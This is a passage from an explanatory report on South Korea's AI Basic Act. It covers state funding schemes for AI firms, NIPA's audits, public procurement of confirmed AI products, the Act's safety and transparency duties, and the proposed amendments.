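- people with disabilities and people aged 65 or over
- recipients of basic livelihood benefits and others on low incomes
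- women whose careers have been interrupted, and job seekers
- employees of small and medium-sized firms outside the capital region
- people who work in farming and fishing.

The draft adds science and engineering personnel, and talented people at universities outside the capital region, to the list of those eligible for cost support under Article 17-2. MSIT's reason was that people who cannot get expensive, powerful AI services may fall behind.

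The draft lists the employees of small regional firms but not the firms themselves. A machinist at a small company in Changwon could qualify for help with an AI subscription, while the employer would have to apply for a voucher. A machinist at a small firm in Seoul would qualify only through another group. Article 17-2 permits support but does not require it, so belonging to a group gives nobody a right to money until a ministry or local government opens a scheme.

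### Money for sellers of AI

Start-ups can also seek investment. Article 18(3) opened the government's fund of funds to AI start-ups in July, but the 2026 budget already included about 300 billion won for a deep-tech and AI start-up fund under the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김돈정, 2026). That is nearly five times the budget for all the vouchers. Investors take a stake in a company and expect it to grow, so this money suits a start-up with an AI product to sell far better than a factory that wants to use one.

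The largest scheme for AI products is also outside NIPA's vouchers, so a company that looks only at NIPA's website will miss most of the money. In June, 11 ministries chose 229 products and services for AX Sprint, which aims to bring them to market within one or two years. Its budget is 754 billion won, about 3.3 billion per product and twelve times the voucher total.

### What the support achieves

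Figures NIPA gave the National Assembly show that it supported 3,087 different AI and software firms from 2022 to 2026. The yearly counts add up to 5,847 because many firms received support in more than one year. The support totalled about 5.22 trillion won, according to 양 (2026), in *與한준호 “AI·SW 기업지원 성과관리 개선 나선 NIPA… 과기부 차원 실행계획으로 이어져야”*. That averages 1.7 billion won per firm, far more than a typical voucher. The total may include GPU purchases or other very large contracts, so the average is not a reliable measure of what a small firm receives.

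Han Jun-ho, a ruling-party member of the science and ICT committee, raised repeat support at NIPA's audit on 15 October 2026. The number of firms that won two or more projects in the same year had already fallen, from 207 in 2022 to 81 in 2026. Repeat support can be sensible, since a company may need one grant to develop a product and another to test it. The bigger gap is in tracking results, and Han asked NIPA to link each firm's total support to its later growth.

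NIPA replied within a week with a plan to keep a cumulative record for each firm and to check sales, investment and jobs more closely. It would use the results to decide on further support and to look for unnecessary duplication. Han welcomed the plan but said it still lacked criteria, including how long NIPA would track a firm after a project ended. Han also wants MSIT to set common rules, because NIA and the research-funding agency IITP support the same kinds of firms.

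The same audit also covered how NIPA selects winners. *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026) reports that NIPA has 7,521 registered assessors, but that over five years 57% of them did no assessments and the busiest 320 did 38% of the total. Those 320 averaged about 14 assessments each, or three a year, which is hardly alarming. Concern about the most active assessors is more justified, since 54 people did at least 20 assessments and one did 38. NIPA's president, Park Yun-kyu, said the agency had widened the pool and raised its expertise, and promised to review repeat participation.

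In 양's account, neither Han nor NIPA cites an evaluation of the vouchers by the Board of Audit or the National Assembly Budget Office. The most useful evidence on adoption comes from hospitals. 이 reports that many regional and smaller hospitals stop using medical AI when support from ministries or local governments ends. Suppliers say at best 50 to 60% of the hospitals in a programme move to a paid contract, and in some programmes none do. One hospital in Gyeonggi province dropped software that helps read chest X-rays because it had no budget for the subscription and saw no direct effect on its income. A hospital in the Chungcheong region is hesitating over a brain-disease product that its doctors like.

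Critics often object that adoption subsidies pay for purchases that would have happened anyway. The objection doesn't fit the Gyeonggi hospital well, because it would probably not have bought the software at full price, so the voucher changed what it did, if only for a while. The objection applies better to hospitals that renew, since some of them could have paid from the start. A high renewal rate is therefore ambiguous, and NIPA could learn more by comparing winners with similar applicants that narrowly missed a grant. Its October plan, as 양 describes it, includes no such comparison.

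Another approach is to run short trials before funding longer projects, as the Ministry of SMEs and Startups is doing with AI agents for small manufacturers. It is funding 24 six-month trials, followed by 16 two-year development projects. A third of the trials will therefore go no further, which limits the loss when an idea fails. NIPA's president has said that 2027 should bring real changes in how companies work, beyond simply adopting AI (최). Trials would be one way to find out which companies are ready for those changes.

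### AI product confirmation

A company that sells AI may gain more from a public contract than from a grant, because the contract also gives it a customer it can point to when selling to others. In practice, the duty of priority consideration in Article 16(3) means officials should consider an AI option when they plan a project, set its budget and write the request for proposals, but they don't have to buy it.

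The Act also protects officials who buy AI. If a purchase causes a loss, the official responsible is not liable unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This protection may matter more than the duty to consider AI, since an official who fears an audit has good reason to choose a familiar product.

AI product confirmation identifies the products that qualify, though MSIT can add others by notice. The procedure is short:

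1. The company applies to KOSA.
2. TTA, which tests and standardises technology, reviews the product. It examines the documents and then carries out a demonstration and an on-site review.
3. If the product passes, the company receives a confirmation that it uses AI. The whole process takes at most 45 days.
4. The company presents the confirmation when it seeks public contracts.

NIPA's vouchers and matching can help a young company find its first users before it applies for confirmation, but NIPA neither receives nor reviews the applications. KOSA receives them and represents many of the applicants, so the value of the confirmation depends heavily on TTA's technical review.

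이 describes three advantages for confirmed products. The first concerns multiple-award contracts, under which the state agrees terms with several suppliers of similar products and public bodies choose among them. These contracts now need at least two competing suppliers instead of three, which helps in a new field where a third may not exist. Confirmed products also get 1.5 extra technical points in some qualification assessments. The buyer normally checks bidders in order of price and takes the first to reach a pass mark, so the points can help a young firm pass but cannot make up for a high price. Finally, the state has relaxed its requirements for past deliveries in unit-price contracts for commercial software. This is probably the most useful change for a start-up, which has no past deliveries to show until somebody buys from it.

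The confirmation is no guarantee of quality or security. Safety and trustworthiness have a separate certification.

### 42Maru's two products

On 16 September 2026, eight weeks after the amended decree took effect, the Korean AI company 42Maru announced that two of its products had passed. LLM42 v.1.1 is a small language model for organisations that keep their networks closed to the internet. RAG42 v.1.3 searches an organisation's own documents and passes the relevant passages to a language model. According to 이, TTA checked that the AI processing worked and produced results, and that the products ran with connected systems.

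Both products can now benefit from the purchasing preferences, and 42Maru plans to sell to ministries, local governments and public institutions. The preferences will help less in defence, one of the markets 42Maru designed LLM42 for, because Article 16(3) does not in principle apply to defence purchasing.

Two months later 42Maru's chief executive, Kim Dong-hwan, told the K-AI Partnership event that Korean AI firms have good technology but few chances to test it in real workplaces. His remark suggests that the confirmation removes only one of the obstacles. A buyer still needs a project, a budget and staff who can run the product. Kim leads the partnership's subcommittee on adoption and was speaking for the industry, so the remark doesn't show that the confirmation was no use to 42Maru.

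TTA examined particular versions of AI products, but companies update these products constantly. Bang Seok-ho, who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, said at a seminar in September that a single acceptance test cannot be enough for such a product. He said a contract should settle who pays for new data and who is liable if an update opens a security hole. He made the same criticism of the state's scheme for innovative products, which requires a prototype to work in real conditions at one point in time.

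### Slow contracts

Confirmation takes at most 45 days, but a public project can take four years from planning to the main contract, according to 최 (2026), in *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*. A preference at the point of purchase does not shorten the wait before it. Son Kyung-ja, who heads a council of public-sector buyers, told a National Assembly debate on 10 August that projects go out of date before they begin. Son also said that buyers lack expertise and that many large system replacements end in lawsuits.

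Kim Woo-je, a professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, explained why ordinary software contracts suit AI badly. A supplier can build every function the buyer asked for and still deliver a system too inaccurate to use, and each further gain in accuracy can cost much more than the last. The state prices software largely by counting its functions, so the price doesn't reflect that cost. Kim proposed a trial before the main contract, a separate fast track for AI, and no penalties for suppliers that work honestly in a trial but miss the target. Maintenance contracts would also have to cover retraining and new data.

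Government officials agreed with much of this but made few promises. 남 (2026), in *공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*, reports that the interior ministry's official wanted more study of trials and honest failure, and said that changes to budgets and fixed-price contracts needed agreement among ministries. MSIT's official said that new pricing rules needed more real cases and better evidence on costs. This is reasonable, but the present rules are one reason there are so few cases. A few trial contracts under special terms would produce the evidence without changing the rules for everyone.

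### The ten public-service projects

The state can also create demand by commissioning services itself. Ministers selected ten AI projects for everyday life in November 2025, and MSIT then chose companies through an open call. The partners presented their plans on 5 June 2026. Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026) lists the projects and their schedule.

| Service | Partner ministry or agency | Due |
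|---|---|---|
| Advice on where to buy farm produce cheaply | Agriculture ministry | End of 2026 |
| Tax advice by phone and chatbot | National Tax Service | End of 2026 |
| Detection of sexual exploitation material and signs of crisis among young people | Gender equality ministry | End of 2026 |
| Personal guides to heritage sites | Korea Heritage Service | End of 2026 |
| Business advice for small merchants | Ministry of SMEs and Startups | Mid-2027 |
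| Safety information on food, medicines and cosmetics | Food and drug safety ministry | Mid-2027 |
| Answers to enquiries to the police | National Police Agency | Mid-2027 |
| Preliminary checks for land and building permits | Land ministry | Mid-2027 |
| Shared detection of phone scams | MSIT | Mid-2027 |
| Analysis of aerial images for dangers at sea | Korea Coast Guard | Mid-2027 |

The companies had already started work when Article 16(3) took effect in July, so these contracts are not evidence that the purchasing preference works. They do give some suppliers, though only a handful, the kind of real-world use that 42Maru's chief executive considers scarce.

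The National Assembly Budget Office has questioned the overlap between an AI platform for civil petitions, the interior ministry's AI assistant and MSIT's free "AI for everyone" service, according to 서 (2026), in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. It also saw a likely overlap between "AI for everyone" and the work of a new MSIT team that develops public services in-house. That team tried to hire 26 specialists and expects to get seven. The opposition wants to cut the team's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won, and on 17 November a budget subcommittee postponed the decision.

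## How industry support meets the Act's safety and trust duties

Public funding for AI does not exempt a company from the Act's safety and trust duties, which depend on what the company supplies and how people use it. These duties apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that build products on somebody else's AI. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that runs its customer chatbot on an outside language model. A company does not become an operator merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

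### What the articles require

The table combines the Ministry of Science and ICT's summary of the November 2025 draft decree with the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide to the rules in force.

| Article | Who it applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 31: transparency | Suppliers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product runs on AI; label generated output |
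| 32: safety | Operators of very large models | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
| 33: confirmation | All AI business operators | Check before launch whether the AI is high-impact |
| 34: management | Suppliers of high-impact AI | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| 35: impact assessment | Suppliers of high-impact AI | Try to assess the effects on people's basic rights |

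Labelling causes the most confusion. A supplier can use a visible label or a machine-readable mark, but if it uses the machine-readable mark, it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). MSIT's guidelines are more flexible about output that stays inside a service than about files that users download or share, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

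Under the draft decree, a supplier of high-impact AI must post its main Article 34 measures, except for trade secrets, on its website and keep the records for five years. If the developer has met these duties, a company that uses the AI in its own service is treated as having met them. Equivalent steps under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, also satisfy them.

Article 35 is less strict, since suppliers only have to make an effort to assess their high-impact products. But it also directs state bodies to give priority to products that have been assessed, so a company that wants public contracts has a commercial reason to do the assessment.

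The final decree kept the draft's computing threshold but seems to have changed what obliges a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea. In the draft, a request for data after an incident could do so. According to the International Trade Administration, the trigger is instead a fine for defying an MSIT order. Details known only from the draft, such as the five-year period, are worth checking against the decree in force.

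### The threshold for very large models

Article 32 can apply only when training a system took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers) in total. The main text of MSIT's English press release wrongly adds "per second", although its annex correctly gives the figure as a cumulative amount. A speed of 10^26 operations per second is far beyond any existing computer, but a cluster doing 10^19 useful operations per second would reach the cumulative threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

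Developers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

A model trained with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations would be at 6% of South Korea's threshold of 10^26, which California also uses. The developer would need nearly 17 times as much training to reach it, or about 167 trillion tokens for a model of the same size. The model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

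State computing support will rarely bring a project near this level. The largest award among the 52 national AI projects was 304 GPUs. Even if each GPU sustained 10^15 useful operations per second, a high estimate for long training runs, the project would need about ten years to reach it. The teams building Korean foundation models have separate allocations and could get there sooner. The decree's other criteria would still apply to a system that reached this level, including whether it uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect basic rights.

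### A subsidised hiring tool

Suppose a start-up wins a public grant to develop software that scores and ranks job applicants for employers. It builds the software on a foreign company's language model.

The start-up is an AI business operator because it supplies an AI product, so Article 33 requires it to check before launch whether the tool is high-impact. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, presents a lawyer's guide to the two-step test in MSIT's guidelines. First, the use must fall within a field listed in the Act, which includes employment assessments in CSET's translation of Article 2. Second, the effect must be serious enough. A program that corrects spelling in CVs would probably not meet the second condition, while one that ranks applicants may in practice determine who is rejected. An employer's final approval makes little difference if staff simply copy the ranking.

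The start-up should write down its reasoning even if it decides that the tool is not high-impact, because it may later have to prove that it checked. If it is unsure, it can apply online to MSIT for a ruling, submitting a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The draft decree gave MSIT 30 days to answer, with one extension of up to 30 more, and required the ministry to explain an extension in writing. Under those terms, an application on 1 March 2027 would be answered by 30 April at the latest. The 2026 AI voucher ran from May to late November, so a company that applied only when such a project began could spend more than a quarter of it waiting for the ruling.

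If the tool is high-impact, the start-up must tell its users that it runs on AI and carry out the Article 34 measures, such as explaining the main criteria behind a score and naming someone who supervises the system. The start-up must also label any text the tool generates about applicants. Article 32 is very unlikely to apply to the start-up's own work. It could apply to the foreign developer of the language model, since the Act covers suppliers abroad, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) points out.

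MSIT's examples for the impact assessment fit this case well. The affected group is job seekers, the right at stake is equality, and the possible harm is discrimination against women. The assessment would also cover how recruiters use the scores, how the start-up measures the effects, and how it would compensate people for losses.

The applicants are in a weaker position. The start-up's user is most naturally read as the employer, so a notice to users might never reach the person being scored. AI product confirmation would not fill this gap, because it does not decide whether a product is high-impact.

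### Fines, advice and money

Companies can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or defying an order to stop or correct a breach. A company with a poor risk plan can therefore be fined for it only after defying an MSIT order to improve the plan. The maximum fine is about 15% of the average AI voucher grant, so losing a customer would hurt many supported companies more than the fine.

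The grace period weakens enforcement further. It covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to Shin & Kim. MSIT makes exceptions only for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The period cannot end before 22 January 2027, although the duties have applied since the Act took effect.

A help desk opened the same day. KOSA runs it with experts from the AI Safety Institute and NIA, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026). Consultations are free and confidential. MSIT aims to answer general questions in three days and those that need detailed legal review in 14, according to Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe use*. The desk cannot rule on whether a product is high-impact.

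KOSA's position is awkward because it advises the same companies it represents. Companies may speak more openly to their own association than to a regulator, which is useful in the Act's first year. But MSIT needs other sources to learn about people AI has harmed.

Article 30 provides for support with verification and certification. In November 2025, MSIT said it planned to secure funding to help companies pay for these and for impact assessments, but it did not specify an amount. It also planned to offer expert advice on transparency and high-impact AI. It is safer for a start-up to confirm that a scheme is open before budgeting for this help.

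MSIT decides high-impact cases and enforces the Act, while the AI Safety Institute studies risks. NIPA has no confirmed role in enforcing Articles 31 to 35.

It is also unconfirmed whether NIPA makes safety or trust checks a condition of funding. Its notice on free GPUs has bans that concern misuse of the chips rather than risks from the models. Applicants can look for safety conditions in each call's selection criteria and funding agreement. NIPA could easily ask every applicant for the Article 33 check, since the law already requires it before launch. This would add almost no work for a careful company and would help NIPA identify which projects need early advice.

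### The dispute over balance

In September 2025 MSIT presented the decree as the "minimum necessary regulation" (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*), and two months later it said it had focused on promoting rather than regulating. It also argued that a clear system would make business and investment decisions easier (Financial News, 2026).

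The first year supports the claim about light regulation much better than the claim about clarity. By late September the help desk had received 461 online queries, 71% of them about transparency (212) or high-impact AI (117). About 13 queries a week is not many for a law that covers a whole industry. That could mean most companies understand their duties, or that many have not looked at them yet. A Startup Alliance survey from before the Act took effect suggests the second explanation, since 98% of Korean AI start-ups said they had no practical system for responding to it. Some may hardly have needed one, though, because a small company with no high-impact product has much less to prepare.

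*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min's opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, calls the regulation "largely symbolic". Writing about the September 2025 draft, Min points to the grace period, the low maximum fine and MSIT's decision not to add to the list of high-impact fields. Min also criticises the rule that excuses a company when its AI developer has already complied, and the computing threshold, for which the piece repeats the "per second" error.

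Min is largely right about penalties so far, but overstates the grace period by treating it as a complete exemption, because MSIT kept the power to act on serious harm. The rule on developers is also narrower than it sounds, since someone still has to do the compliance work. In the hiring example, the start-up's compliance would relieve its customers of that work, which gives the start-up a reason to comply and to advertise that it does. A duty can also change behaviour without a fine if customers or investors ask about it.

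Min expects real oversight to come from privacy law instead. Yang Seung-yeop lends this some support in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on AI and social security. Yang finds that the AI Basic Act leans towards promotion and notes that Article 37-2 of the privacy act already gives people the right to know about and consent to AI's use of their data.

ITIF has the opposite worry, warning in its Korean edition that the regulatory part of the Act could undermine the promotion provisions. It praises the provisions on data, clusters, skilled people and overseas expansion as a possible model for other countries. But it considers the definition of AI too broad and expects the threshold, labels and high-impact process to produce paperwork rather than accountability. Some of its complaints are about promotion, including the priority for small firms and the rigid research mandates,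 so narrowing the trust duties would not address them.

ITIF's warning is hard to test while MSIT is holding back enforcement. State spending on AI computing is due to rise sharply in 2027, so regulation has not visibly limited government support for the industry. Companies could still bear significant costs, because they pay lawyers and redesign products long before they face fines.

Industry groups have the best evidence for their complaint that duties are unclear. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked MSIT to separate developers' duties from those of companies that deploy AI, and to define users as the people who ultimately receive a service. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked for more detail and guidance. The help desk's two most common subjects are close to these requests. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that opinions can differ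 on what counts as a "significant impact" and that binding legislation should settle it rather than a ministerial notice.

MSIT had limited time to prepare, but it also left much of the work until late. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges the preparations during 2025 insufficient.

### People affected by AI decisions

Korean civil society groups want stronger protection for people subject to AI decisions. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave an example of the gap at a seminar on 16 November 2026 (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI could argue that it supplies loans and only uses AI internally, so it is not an AI business operator and does not have to tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not say that this reading is correct, but wants the law to rule it out. The draft decree makes the argument easier to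 make because it exempts purely internal business use from the transparency duty.

An applicant who doesn't know that AI was involved can hardly challenge the result. The Act also contains little about compensation, as Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the same seminar. He wants records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and a clearer division of responsibility when a later update causes the fault. But he also wants lawmakers to study the social and economic effects of new rules before passing them.

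Samples of companies' written self-checks would be better evidence of how much this gap matters in practice than the number of high-impact rulings. A low number of rulings would be ambiguous, because companies judge their own products first and need not ask MSIT. Public accounts of the Act's first year also cover help-desk queries much more than rulings, fines or certificates, and those totals remain unconfirmed.

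### Changes under discussion

MSIT set up a study group of about 50 people at the end of March 2026, with panels for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. The drafting that began in September builds on the group's proposals, and NIA does the practical work. According to 이, NIA may offer two or more versions of an article where the panels disagree sharply. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter.

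Members of the National Assembly have not waited for it. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August alone, as 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports. The main proposals pull in different directions:

- Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add labels that people can see.
- Kim Woo-young's bill would remove the labelling duty for simple editing, such as colour correction.
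- Jeon Jong-deok's bill would count AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management as high-impact.
- Kim Hyun's bill would make companies set limits on what an AI agent may do before they release it.

In September, Cha Ji-ho and 11 other National Assembly members proposed a separate law on citizens' rights. It would let people demand an explanation of an AI decision, object to it and ask for a review. It would also create a committee that could investigate violations and order corrections (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*).

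The National AI Strategy Committee's legislative principles of 6 November call for clearer duties rather than more of them, which favours Ahn's bill over some of the others. They also allow fast legislation when AI misuse creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. According to 조's report of the meeting, Ha Jung-woo, the committee's full-time vice-chair, said the aim was to give companies predictability and reassure the public.

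Those aims can conflict. Jeon's bill would clarify the status of workplace AI but would also impose duties on more companies, and Cha's separate law goes against the committee's preference for amending existing laws. 김 reports that members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, so the principles may at least reduce duplication. But they also make new protections harder to obtain, because people may have to show that a danger is already real before the government acts. If the Assembly has not amended the Act by 22 January 2027, MSIT will have to choose between extending the grace period and enforcing definitions it is still rewriting.
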